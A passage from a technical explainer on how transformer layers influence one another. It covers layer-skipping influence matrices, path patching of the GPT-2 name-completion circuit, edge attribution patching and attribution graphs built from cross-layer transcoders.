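In a chain like this one, removing layer $s$ shrinks the stream by the same proportion at every later layer. If all the layers have the same multiplier $g$, every entry in the matrix equals $g/(1+g)$, which is 23% when $g = 0.3$. A late layer in such a chain has a larger direct share and fewer later layers to influence, but it influences each of them as much as an early layer does.

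### Results in Llama, Qwen and OLMo

When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, the contributions of many later layers changed strongly. Skipping a layer in the second half had much less effect on later layers, but by their measure of output change, it affected the prediction at the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did. They concluded that each late layer adjusts the predicted probabilities largely on its own, using information already in the residual stream.

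The contrast between the two halves of the network was sharper in the future-only version. Skipping layers in the second half barely changed what later layers did at future tokens, except for some layers at the very top. It also changed the predictions at those tokens much less than skipping layers in the first half did. The paper's abstract is easy to misread because it reports a much smaller effect of late layers on "output predictions" without specifying that this applies to future tokens.

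The 8B and 405B versions of Llama showed the same pattern. Instruction tuning made all layers of the 70B model somewhat more important for future predictions, but the difference between the halves remained. The pattern was weaker in the Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the final paper, Csordás and colleagues report the general result for Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 together. They also found no shift towards later layers on harder problems, and a comparison of a shallow and a deep Qwen model suggested that the deep one spreads similar computations over more layers.

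In Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, early layers had little influence on one another across tokens, and the model seemed to start combining information from different tokens only at around layer 40. From that depth on, the output of all the earlier layers appeared to matter. The local map showed a single layer that used the output of many layers below it and moved most of their information to future tokens at once. An early layer's output could therefore be used much later even if it had little influence on the next few layers. Late layers still had little effect on future predictions.

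In Llama, the bright spots on the local maps mark pairs of layers where one builds directly on the other. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the spots in the future-only maps come from mechanisms such as induction heads. These attention heads use information from a head in a lower layer to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The maps show only that the later layer responds and do not identify the mechanism.

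The future-only experiment also leaves out one way late layers affect later tokens. The prompt is fixed in that experiment, so a changed prediction at one position does not change the next input. When a model generates text, its late layers help choose each token, which then enters the network at layer 1. A late layer can therefore change the whole continuation even if no later position reads its vector. This may help explain a result in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025). When the researchers scored models by the likelihood of given answers, pruning most layers preserved performance and only the first few layers were critical. Middle and deeper layers became indispensable for reasoning and long-range coherence when the models had to generate text.

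### Size and direction of the contributions

Csordás and colleagues supported their interpretation with three measures that don't require skipping layers. The simplest is the relative norm, the length of a layer's contribution divided by the length of the stream it enters, $\lVert c_l\rVert/\lVert h_{l-1}\rVert$. In Llama 3.1 70B, it was fairly steady through the first half, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. In the Qwen 3 models, it fell less with depth, especially in the 14B version.

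Csordás and colleagues used another measure, the cosine similarity between each layer's contribution and the stream that the layer reads. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A positive value suggests that the layer strengthens something already in the stream, a negative value suggests that it erases something, and a value near zero suggests that it writes something new.

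In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine was close to zero for the first layer, mostly positive for the next few, and largely negative for the rest of the first half. The sign switched abruptly around the middle, and layers in the second half mostly strengthened what was already in the stream. The other models showed a similar pattern. Csordás and colleagues point out that a single cosine can't separate a mixture of effects. If a layer erases one feature and writes another, the cosine reflects the erasure but not the new feature. Models may also store many features in overlapping directions, in which case the simple interpretation of the sign may not hold.

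The third measure was the logit lens. Up to the middle of the network, the predictions it decoded had little in common with the final predictions. From about the depth where the cosine changed sign, the decoded distribution started to get closer to the final one, and the overlap between their five most likely tokens increased sharply.

All these changes occur at roughly the same depth, which makes a real transition in the model more likely, but the measures are not independent. When a layer adds a relatively small vector, removing that layer changes the input of later layers only slightly, so a drop in relative norm tends to lower the influence entries as well. The logit lens must also agree fully with the final prediction after the last layer, so some improvement with depth is inevitable, and the abrupt start of the improvement is better evidence of a transition than the improvement itself.

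### Small changes with large effects

A layer that changes the stream only slightly can still be essential. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove this for a popular measure of layer importance. The measure is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the stream before and after a layer, averaged over tokens. A layer that barely changes the stream's direction scores near zero, and many pruning methods treat such layers as dispensable.

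The theorem covers any finite set of distinct inputs with assigned labels, and any positive target score, however small. For each such choice, there is a transformer with at least three layers that labels every input correctly. One of its intermediate layers has exactly the target score, and every other layer scores higher. Removing the lowest-scoring layer makes the model mislabel every input.

The construction depends on later layers amplifying the small change, which Hinostroza and colleagues call a snowball effect. It also depends on other layers making large changes in parts of the stream that don't affect the prediction, which gives those layers higher scores without making them useful.

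An example with a two-entry stream shows how this works. The model answers A if the first entry is positive at the end and B if it is negative, and the second entry doesn't affect the answer. For an input whose correct answer is A, the stream before layer 2 is (−0.05, 10). Layer 2 adds (0.1, 0), which changes the stream's direction so little that the layer's score is 0.00005. Layer 3 then adds 200 times the first entry to that entry, which brings it to 10.05, so the model answers A. If layer 2 is removed, the first entry ends at −10.05 and the model answers B.

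This is a serious problem for any argument from relative norm or from the similarity of successive streams. It is less of a problem for the influence matrix, which would detect the effect here because skipping layer 2 changes layer 3's contribution from 10 to −10, an entry of 200%. If the late layers of Llama worked by this kind of amplification, and the amplified change made up a large part of what later layers add, the skipping experiment would probably have shown it.

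That condition can fail, because the entry measures length in all directions equally. Suppose that layer 3 also adds 1,000 to the vector's second entry, which the output ignores. Layer 3's contribution is then about 1,000 long, so the change of 20 caused by skipping layer 2 is only 2%, but the answer still flips from A to B. A low entry therefore shows that most of a later layer's vector stayed the same, but the small change could be what matters for the prediction.

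Small changes can also add up. In an 80-layer model, 39 layers come after layer 41. If skipping layer 41 changed each later layer's contribution by 5%, all in the same direction, the combined change would be almost twice the length of a typical contribution. If the changes pointed in unrelated directions, the combined change would be about 0.3 times that length. Low entries make a large indirect effect less likely, but ruling one out requires measuring the direct effect of the same layers separately.

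Hinostroza and colleagues also tested the similarity score on trained models. They removed layers one at a time from Mistral, Pythia and OLMo and compared the loss of accuracy on ten datasets with the score. Over the 28 middle layers, the strength of the correlation was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. The score gave a layer the wrong exact rank in 93.8% of cases, which is barely better than the roughly 96% expected from a random ranking of 28 layers. Hinostroza and colleagues count 53.6% of cases as substantial errors.

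Layer 16 of OLMo was the clearest example. It barely changed the direction of the residual stream, but removing it reduced accuracy by an average of 66% across the ten datasets and brought the model down to chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Hinostroza and colleagues attribute this to a snowball effect in the trained model, in which later layers amplify a small change. The large drop in accuracy is consistent with this explanation, but they did not trace the amplification through the later layers as an influence matrix would.

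### What a maximum over ten prompts can establish

Each entry is the largest change across all token positions, so a low entry means that the later layer changed little at every position in the sample. A high entry may come from a single token, possibly one where the later layer normally adds so little that even a small change is large by comparison. The evidence that late layers have a weak influence is therefore stronger than the evidence that early layers have a strong one, because the strong influence may occur at only a few positions.

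Taking the maximum change in output probabilities over tokens weakens the claim that late layers matter as much as early ones for the current prediction. If a model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, a change of one point in the difference between their logits moves the probabilities from 50–50 to 73–27. On Csordás and colleagues' scale, this is a distance of 0.33, compared with at most 1.41 for a complete switch from one certain prediction to another. Ten word problems probably contain some tokens where the model is this uncertain, so the result could mean only that each late layer matters a lot for at least one token in the sample. An average over tokens would show whether late layers matter as much as early ones in general.

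Ten prompts may also miss rare mechanisms, because the maximum only reflects what the prompts trigger. A layer's importance varies widely between tasks. In Hinostroza and colleagues' tests, removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on maths instructions but by only about 1% on coding instructions. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on the maths set and lowered it by about 6% on the coding set. These total effects don't show which later layers were involved, but they make it risky to assume that a pattern found on one maths dataset holds for everything a model does.

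*Do Agents Think Deeper?* applied layer skipping and other measures to complete sessions in which AI agents did research, wrote code or processed tables over many turns. It reports that the models used depth differently in these sessions than on single-turn tasks.

### How skipping distorts the results

Skipping a layer is a form of zero ablation, so the outputs of later layers may change simply because their input is abnormal, even if they do not normally use what the missing layer supplied. This is probably a larger problem for early layers, because their contributions are large relative to the residual stream and the disturbance from removing them has more layers in which to grow.

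This distortion, like the use of the maximum, mostly raises entries. The entries for late layers are low despite both, so the objection doesn't much weaken the claim that these layers have little influence on later contributions. The bright upper part of the matrix is harder to interpret because its entries reflect both real use of the early layers' output and damage from the intervention.

A control by Kim and Lim suggests that damage is not the whole explanation. For neighbouring layers, they measure dependence with the same ratio as the entry in the influence matrix, but averaged over tokens. They also extended the measure to groups of up to six consecutive layers. For three layers, they take the change in the last layer's output when all three are active and remove whatever one or two of the layers can explain without the others. The remaining change comes from computation that needs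 all three. The influence matrix can't show such computation because the experimenter skips only one layer at a time.

Kim and Lim then subtracted this joint part from the stream and compared the damage with that from subtracting a random vector of the same length. In the largest Pythia model, with 6.9 billion parameters, removing the three-layer part multiplied perplexity by 809, while removing the random vector only doubled it. The joint part did more damage in all 35 combinations of model and group size. The differences were small in Amber-7B, where removing the three-layer part multiplied perplexity by 1.8 and removing the random vector multiplied it by 1.05. Calculating the joint part still involves skipping layers, so the test doesn't fully avoid the problem. It does show that the dependence between layers has a specific direction, and that removing it damages the model's predictions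 more than a random change of the same size.

### Position and training

A shortage of later layers can't explain why the entries fell in Llama 3.1 70B, because every entry is the same in a chain of identical layers. Growth of the residual stream can explain part of the fall, but it would normally produce a gradual decline rather than a sharp drop in the middle.

Training also changes the pattern. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* found that models that started shallow and gained middle layers during training used their depth more effectively than models trained at full depth from the start. This suggests that a layer's influence depends on how the model was trained as well as on the layer's position.

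Kim and Lim followed a small model, Pythia-410M, from initialisation through training. The dependence in groups of three to six layers was weak at first. It grew during training and became concentrated in a band of layers close to, but not at, the start of the network. This agrees with the influence matrix for Llama. Because Kim and Lim used averages, the pattern is less likely to be caused by a few unusual tokens.

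Their results for pairs of neighbouring layers fit this pattern less well. In five of the seven models, the pair with the strongest dependence was close to the top of the network, such as layers 29 and 30 in the 32-layer Amber-7B. But for blocks of four consecutive layers, the highest-scoring block started within the first five layers in every model except Amber-7B. In Amber-7B, the top of the network scored highest for every block size listed and the lowest-scoring blocks were near the bottom, the opposite of what the Llama results would suggest.

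The models in this comparison are older and much smaller than Llama 3.1 70B, and the text came from Wikipedia articles instead of maths problems. The strong pairs near the top may also correspond to the last few layers of Llama, where Csordás and colleagues found larger contributions and some influence on future tokens. Even so, the results are evidence against the view that every layer in the second half of a network adds to the residual stream independently of the others. They fit better with weak influence among the upper-middle layers and stronger influence among a few layers at the top.

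### The same experiment on protein models

Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, repeated the future-only experiment on protein language models, which are transformers trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins much as language models are trained on text. The researchers tested 26 models from seven families on 40 randomly chosen proteins. As in the original experiment, they took the largest change over positions and inputs.

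Two of the families, ProGen2 and ProGen3, predict the next amino acid from the earlier ones, so the original procedure works for them unchanged. The other five have no future tokens in the usual sense, because they predict hidden amino acids from both sides or reconstruct a corrupted sequence in several steps. For these models, Siji and colleagues hid 15% of the amino acids. They skipped a layer at a random 20–80% of the hidden positions and a random 20–80% of the visible ones, then measured changes at the remaining hidden positions. The test therefore still measures whether information written at one position affects the computation at another.

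In most models, skipping an early or middle layer changed later layers more than skipping a late one did. In the ESM2 family, this difference was visible in the model with 35 million parameters, clear at 150 million and stronger at larger sizes. In the 15-billion-parameter model, the largest, skipping many of the layers in the second half had little effect on the layers after them. ProGen3 showed the same general pattern, but the pattern did not become stronger with size. Siji and colleagues suggest this may be because ProGen3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

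All five families without a left-to-right order had two regions of weak influence, one among the early layers and one among the late ones. The early layers have almost the whole network above them, so their weak influence is further evidence that the number of remaining layers does not determine influence. Siji and colleagues suspect that the early layers build up features at each position and that the model combines them across positions only later. The measure would miss the first stage because it records only one position's effects on another. Qwen 3 32B, which predicts text from left to right, had a similar early region, so whether a model is trained left to right can't be the only factor.

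ESM3, which takes both the sequence and the three-dimensional structure of a protein as input, was the main exception to the general pattern. Its layers with the weakest influence were mostly at the start. Its late layers also had weak effects, but the boundary was less clear. Siji and colleagues gave the model only the sequence of a protein, then only its structure, and compared the resulting streams. The two streams were very similar through roughly the first 60% of the layers and then diverged. Siji and colleagues propose that the early layers bring the two kinds of input into a common form, which the later layers then use for the main computation. DPLM2, the other family that accepts both kinds of input, showed no such transition. They note that DPLM2 starts from a trained sequence-only model and uses the same output layer for both inputs, while ESM3 has a separate one for each.

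## Testing single connections between layers

The influence matrix shows which later layers add something different when an earlier layer is missing, but not whether those changes affect the prediction. Path patching can isolate the route from a component to the logits, and it can also test the link between two components. The experimenter picks a sender and a receiver, alters only what the receiver gets from the sender, and measures how the model's output changes.

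### Changing what one receiver gets

Suppose layer $s$ is the sender and adds $c_s$ on the ordinary prompt and $c'_s$ on a counterfactual prompt that lacks the information under study. Layer $l$ is the receiver. It normally reads $h_{l-1}$, and in the patched run it reads

$$h_{l-1} - c_s + c'_s$$

The layers between the two keep their ordinary contributions. Layer $l$ computes a new contribution from the altered input, and all later layers run on the result. The change in the logits measures the effect of this one connection.

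In the three-layer toy network, with zero as the replacement, this gives the following drops in the output:

| Sender | Through layer 2 first | Through layer 3 first | Straight to the output | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Layer 2 | | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Layer 3 | | | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Each row adds up to the layer's total effect, but the sum is exact only because the toy network is linear. Entries in different rows overlap. For example, the path from layer 1 through layer 2 and then layer 3 contributes 0.04 to both the 0.24 and the 0.12.

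Each run tests one connection on one pair of prompts, so testing every connection between whole layers in an 80-layer model takes 3,160 runs per pair of prompts. Chinchilla, which has 80 layers, has about 13 million pairs of heads and MLPs in different layers. Each head also reads the residual stream separately for its queries and keys, which together determine where it attends, and for its values, which determine what it copies. Counting these as separate receivers raises the number to about 40 million, and separating the token positions multiplies it again. Even GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 connections, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026).

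### A chain of heads in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues used path patching to find out how GPT-2 small solves the name-completion task that Li and Janson later used. In one example sentence, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands someone a drink, so the model should supply "Mary", the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the other name on average, and ranked it higher 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% on the same task, probably because it required the right name to beat every other token as well. Wang and colleagues made their counterfactual prompts by putting three unrelated names into the same sentence template.

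The researchers started at the logits and worked backwards. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) did the most to raise the right name's lead directly. At the final position, these heads put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary", and they copy whatever name they attend to. The researchers then looked for why these heads attend to "Mary" and not to "John", and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that influence their queries. When they swapped the output of those four heads only on its way to these queries, the copying heads shifted their attention towards the first "John". Two more rounds of the same search led to the start of the network.

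| Heads (layer.head) | What they do | Where their output goes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, 4.11 | Record, at the token after the first "John", which token came before it | Keys of heads 5.5 and 6.9 |
| 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 | Detect, at the second "John", that the name has already occurred and where | Values of the layer 7 and 8 heads |
| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry this information to the final position | Queries of the copying heads |
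| 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name | Logits |

The longest route therefore has four attention steps in sequence before the logits. Most of the information passed along it is a location, which later heads use but would make no sense as a prediction. Wang and colleagues showed this by replacing the output of the four heads in layers 7 and 8 with their output on altered sentences, then letting all later parts of the model run normally. This measures the total effect of the four heads and does not isolate a single connection.

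| Information about the repeated name's location | Information about which name it is | Lead of the right name |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 3.55 |
| Correct | Random | 2.45 |
| Correct | Reversed | 1.77 |
| Reversed | Correct | −0.99 |
| Reversed | Random | −1.96 |
| Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 |

Reversing the location alone made the model prefer the wrong name. Also reversing the name's identity made that preference almost as strong as the original preference for the right name. The location information comes from the early heads. When the researchers replaced the duplicate-detecting heads' outputs with outputs from sentences with a different location, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by at least 88% as much as when they altered the layer 7 and 8 heads. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same location had less than 8% of that effect.

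On this task, early heads feed middle heads, and late heads write the answer. Part of this pattern follows from the search method, because a search that starts at the logits always finds a chain whose last heads write to them directly. But the method did not guarantee that the heads with the strongest direct effect on the logits would be in layers 9 to 11, or that they would depend on heads only one to three layers below. The definition of a connection is also slightly looser here than in the toy network. Wang and colleagues held the other heads fixed but let the MLPs between the sending and receiving heads recompute, so an effect that passes through an MLP still counts as a connection between the two heads. They did not trace the MLPs' role. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but the model could not do the task when all the later ones were removed together.

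The full circuit has 26 heads, including some that lower the right answer's logit and others that take over when the copying heads are missing. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when all other heads were replaced by their averages. A harder test removed the same heads from both the circuit and the whole model, then compared the results. A search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the two results differ by up to 3.09, so the circuit is an incomplete account of the model's behavior.

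With a coarser experiment, researchers can look for the same kind of division in much larger models. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt combined a context, such as a story, with a request, such as a question about the story's setting. They copied the whole residual stream at the last position of a middle layer from one run into another run with a different story and question. The model then answered the first question about the second story. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the model gave the correct token more than 70% of its usual probability.

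This intervention tests all the connections that cross one depth at one position together. It shows that the middle layers supply the later layers with the request, which the later layers use to fetch the answer from the story. It doesn't show which layers before that depth are connected to which layers after it.

### Estimating every connection from one gradient

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate runs with an estimate based on derivatives. Let $M$ be the measure of interest, such as the lead of "Mary" over "John", and let $M_r(x)$ be its value when receiver $r$ reads $x$ and everything else in its input-independent surroundings stays as it was. The exact effect of a connection is

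$$M_r(x_r - c_s + c'_s) - M_r(x_r)$$

where $x_r$ is what the receiver ordinarily reads. For a small change, the difference is approximately the change in the input multiplied by the slope of $M_r$, which gives

$$\mathrm{score}(s,r) = (c'_s - c_s)\cdot \nabla M_r(x_r)$$

The first factor, the sender's change, depends only on the sender, and the second, the slope at the receiver's input, depends only on the receiver. Running the model once on each prompt therefore gives every sender's change, and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives the slope at every receiver's input. The score of any connection is the dot product of its sender's change and its receiver's slope. This method, called edge attribution patching, needs the same number of runs however many connections the model has.

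Syed and colleagues compared the scores with circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand for three tasks. On two of the three, the scores identified the known connections better than ACDC, an automated search that performs the real interventions one at a time. They note that the hand-made circuits are imperfect, so the comparison tests agreement with earlier research more than accuracy.

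The estimates from edge attribution patching did much worse when compared directly with real patching. On a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were on average about twice as large as the real effects. Halving every score would not fix the estimates, because the fit is so loose. Edge attribution patching is therefore better suited to finding candidate connections than to measuring their effects. Syed and colleagues recommend using it first, then running the slower search on the connections that remain.

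### Where the straight-line estimate fails

The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant from the ordinary input to the counterfactual one. In the toy network with the squared third layer, removing layer 1's 0.5 from layer 3's input lowered layer 3's contribution by 0.185. The slope at the ordinary input of 2.1 is 0.42, so the estimate is 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.21, which is 14% too high. Syed and colleagues saw errors of this kind when they moved single connections gradually from their ordinary values to their counterfactual ones, as the effect levelled off but the linear estimate kept rising.

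Saturation causes larger errors in the other direction. Suppose a head puts 99.9% of its attention on one word and 0.1% on another, and the counterfactual would reverse this. Each weight would really change by 99.8 percentage points, but the linear estimate is only 1.4 points because the weights barely respond to small changes at the starting point. A connection that completely controls where a head attends can therefore get a score near zero.

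The method fails entirely if the slope of the measure is zero, as happens with KL divergence, a common measure of how far the patched predictions are from the ordinary ones. KL divergence is zero in the ordinary run and can't go below zero, so it is at its minimum there, its slope is zero, and every connection scores zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using measures such as the logit difference.

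Integrated gradients, an older method for attributing predictions to inputs, reduces the first two errors by averaging the slope over several points between the two inputs:

$$\mathrm{score}_{\mathrm{IG}}(s,r) = (c'_s - c_s)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla M_r(x^{(k)})$$

In the squared toy network, the average slope between 2.1 and 1.6 is 0.37, which gives exactly 0.185. For the saturated head, averaging over five evenly spaced points raises the estimate from 1.4 to 86 points. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods, credits a later paper by Hanna and other colleagues with using this idea to find more faithful circuits. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) used their version for all its circuit searches.

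In practice, each intermediate run partially applies every patch at once, as described in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studied the same name task in a model that uses recurrent layers instead of attention. The slope for one connection therefore comes from a model in which all the other connections have also partly changed, so the result may not match what path patching would give for that connection alone.

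### Adding the scores into a layer table

Researchers can add up the scores of individual connections to get one number for each pair of layers. The Mamba study, for example, summed each score over token positions and over the entries of the stream, then averaged it over prompts. With heads and MLPs, the layer table is

$$T(s,l) = \sum_{i \in s}\;\sum_{j \in l} \mathrm{score}(i,j)$$

For the basic linear scores, adding up the scores of a layer's senders (its heads and MLP) gives the score for replacing the layer's entire contribution, because the senders' outputs sum to that contribution.

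The table becomes more useful with one extra column for the logits. By the chain rule, the scores of all the connections that leave a layer add up to the linear estimate of its total effect, just as the rows of the toy table add up to the exact one. Dividing the logits entry by the row's sum then estimates the layer's direct share. (If the table treats attention and MLP sublayers separately, it also needs an entry for attention feeding the MLP in the same layer.)

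The main problem with adding up connections' effects is that they can have opposite signs. In the name task, head 10.0 increases the correct name's lead, while head 10.7 in the same layer reduces it. These effects partly cancel in a signed sum, so a layer with several strong connections can look inactive. Averaging over prompts can also hide a connection that helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

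Summing absolute scores prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling, but it also accumulates noise. A thousand connections with random scores of plus or minus 0.01 have a typical signed sum of about 0.3 and an absolute sum of 10. *Beyond Patching* describes adding absolute scores over all the connections of a component. This is a reasonable way to rank components, but the total no longer estimates the effect of any intervention and can't be used to calculate a direct share.

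A layer table also doesn't show whether two connections form a chain. Even if the entries from layer 3 to layer 7 and from layer 7 to layer 9 are both strong, the two connections may involve different heads, tokens or prompts. Wang and colleagues could establish a chain because each of their searches followed the effect through the heads they had already found.

### Reading connections from the weights

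A much cheaper method needs no prompts. The linear map in each attention head is a fixed matrix, $W_{OV}$. If an earlier head writes only in directions that a later head's matrix ignores, the later head can't copy anything from it. Ferrando and colleagues give the composition score that Elhage and colleagues proposed for this:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{OV}^{1}W_{OV}^{2}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV}^{1}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{2}\rVert_F}$$

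The subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the first head writes in a single direction and the second reads from a single direction, the score is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. If the first head writes equally in two directions and the second reads only one of them, the score is 0.71. Similar scores use the matrix that determines the second head's attention to test whether the first head can affect its queries or keys.

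Two random matrices score about 0.036 on average in a stream with 768 entries, the size in GPT-2 small, so a raw score means little until the researcher subtracts this baseline. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the scores helped to identify a first-layer head that attends to the previous token. Induction heads in the second layer use this head's output to compute their keys. Wang and colleagues found the same kind of link in GPT-2 small by patching.

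But the weights show only that a later head could read an earlier one. The score doesn't account for how large the vectors are on real text, whether the later head attends to the position where the information is, or what an MLP in between does to it. Later work on smaller units shows how misleading weights can be. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) calculated weight-based connections between learned features of an 18-layer language model, then checked about 150 million tokens to see which pairs of features were ever active together. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a substantial proportion connected features that were never active together in that text, so those connections probably have no effect in normal use.

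### Features with a separate output for each later layer

The features in that study come from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that Ameisen and colleagues trained to reproduce the outputs of a language model's MLPs. A feature is one of its learned units, which is active on few tokens and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and has a separate output vector for the MLP at that layer and for every later one. Let $x_k$ be what the MLP in layer $k$ reads, $E_k$ the matrix that computes the features and $D_{k\to l}$ the matrix of their output vectors for layer $l$. Then

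$$a_k = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(x_k E_k), \qquad \hat m_l = \sum_{k \le l} a_k D_{k\to l}$$

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero, and $\hat m_l$ is the transcoder's approximation of the MLP output $m_l$. Training minimises the difference between $\hat m_l$ and $m_l$, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

Since each feature has one output vector per layer, a researcher can list the layers it writes to and compare the lengths of the vectors. Ameisen and colleagues found that some features write mainly to one layer or a few, others have strong outputs all the way to the last layer, and most fall somewhere in between.

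A layer 1 feature's output vector for layer 10 stands in for something the original model's layer 10 MLP computed. A long list of such layers therefore means that much of what the later MLPs add can be predicted from an early feature. In the original model, those MLPs may have responded to the feature one after another, so the list is slightly different from a list of the later layers that use the feature.

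To trace a particular prediction, Ameisen and colleagues built an attribution graph. They held the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values for the prompt and added the transcoder's errors back in as constants, so that the outputs match the original model's exactly. Every connection between features then becomes linear. The strength of the connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

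$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{l=l_s}^{l_t-1} d_{s\to l}\,J_{l\to t}\,e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the sending feature and $d_{s\to l}$ is its output vector for layer $l$. The matrix $J_{l\to t}$ carries that vector through the stream and the fixed attention heads to the receiver, and $e_t$ is the direction the receiving feature responds to. The strengths of all incoming connections sum to the receiver's input before the threshold. The same calculation gives the strengths of connections from features to logits.

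In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for the word "Analytics" contribute to the answer mostly through features in layers 13 and above that promote "A" in the second place, "DA" and finally "DAG". To check this, the researchers suppressed the "Analytics" features over increasingly long ranges of layers. Their method blocks any response within the range it alters, so they expected the effect on the answer to level off before layer 13 and then shrink. Across their examples, features for particular input words are common in early layers, and features that promote particular output words are common in late layers.

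### What counts as a direct connection to the logits

In an attribution graph, a direct edge from a feature to a logit covers every route that doesn't pass through another feature. This includes routes through later attention heads, which count as indirect effects under the definitions in the first section. When the model completed a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, Ameisen and colleagues found edges of this kind, running from features for his name to "basketball" through attention heads alone. The name features also contributed to "basketball" through intermediate basketball features.

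Cross-layer outputs shorten the paths further. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in layer 1. On a similar prompt, the average path from the input to the logits had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer one. Ameisen and colleagues consider the shorter graphs easier to read but acknowledge that the graphs' causal structure differs from the original model's. The penalty on active features probably contributes to the shorter paths, since one feature with outputs in many layers can replace several active features. Any share of direct edges calculated from these graphs would therefore tend to overstate direct writing in the original model.

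Multi-step routes still matter in them. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature, one at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A feature's influence on the logits over all routes predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge alone.

### What the graphs leave out

The transcoder imitates the MLPs imperfectly. The largest version for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, had an average normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. A version with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger commercial model, had an error of 21.7%. When the transcoder replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model and ran without corrections, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers chose prompts that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions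 do not inflate this figure.

In the graph, each error appears as a node with outgoing connections but no incoming ones. If an error at layer 12 depends on something layer 3 wrote, the graph omits that part of layer 3's indirect influence. For a prompt that the model completes with "telephone", 61% of the influence on the logits traced back to the input tokens and the rest to error nodes, compared with 37% to the input tokens with per-layer transcoders.

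Connections that span many layers are the least reliable. Ameisen and colleagues applied the same disturbance to the original model and its linear imitation and compared the results. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancy grew considerably over further layers. In a separate test, the strength of influence between two features in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The tests of individual links are less demanding than they look because, with attention fixed, the first step of an intervention follows almost automatically from how the graph is built. Only the later knock-on effects test whether the graph is right.

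Fixed attention weights are a more fundamental limitation, because they exclude any influence on where a head attends. In the name task, the layer 7 and 8 heads affect the answer mainly through the queries of the copying heads. A graph with fixed attention would show "Mary" passing to the output, but not why the heads copied that name. Ameisen and colleagues describe the same failure in a sentence that repeats "Aunt Sally" and in a multiple-choice question, where the graph shows that the model copied the letter B but not how it recognised the right answer.

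*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for explaining attention weights by interactions between features, and adds the results to attribution graphs. Each interaction involves a pair of features, because an attention score depends on one vector at the attending position and another at the position it attends to. The number of possible connections therefore grows with the square of the number of features.

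Other groups can now apply the basic method to models with public weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library, *circuit-tracer*, that calculates the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token on every other feature and on the logits. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other organisations. Training the transcoder takes the most computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100 processor for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter one. The second estimate also assumes more features and more training text.

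## Using derivatives to trace a layer's influence

The gradients in edge attribution patching show how one number, such as the lead of "Mary" over "John", responds to small changes in a component's input. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that does the same for a whole vector. For example, the Jacobian from the residual stream after layer 10 to the stream after layer 30 shows how any small change in the first would alter the second.

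### One factor for each layer

Take a single position first, and let $R_l$ be the Jacobian of layer $l$'s contribution with respect to the stream that the layer reads:

$$R_l = \frac{\partial c_l}{\partial h_{l-1}}$$

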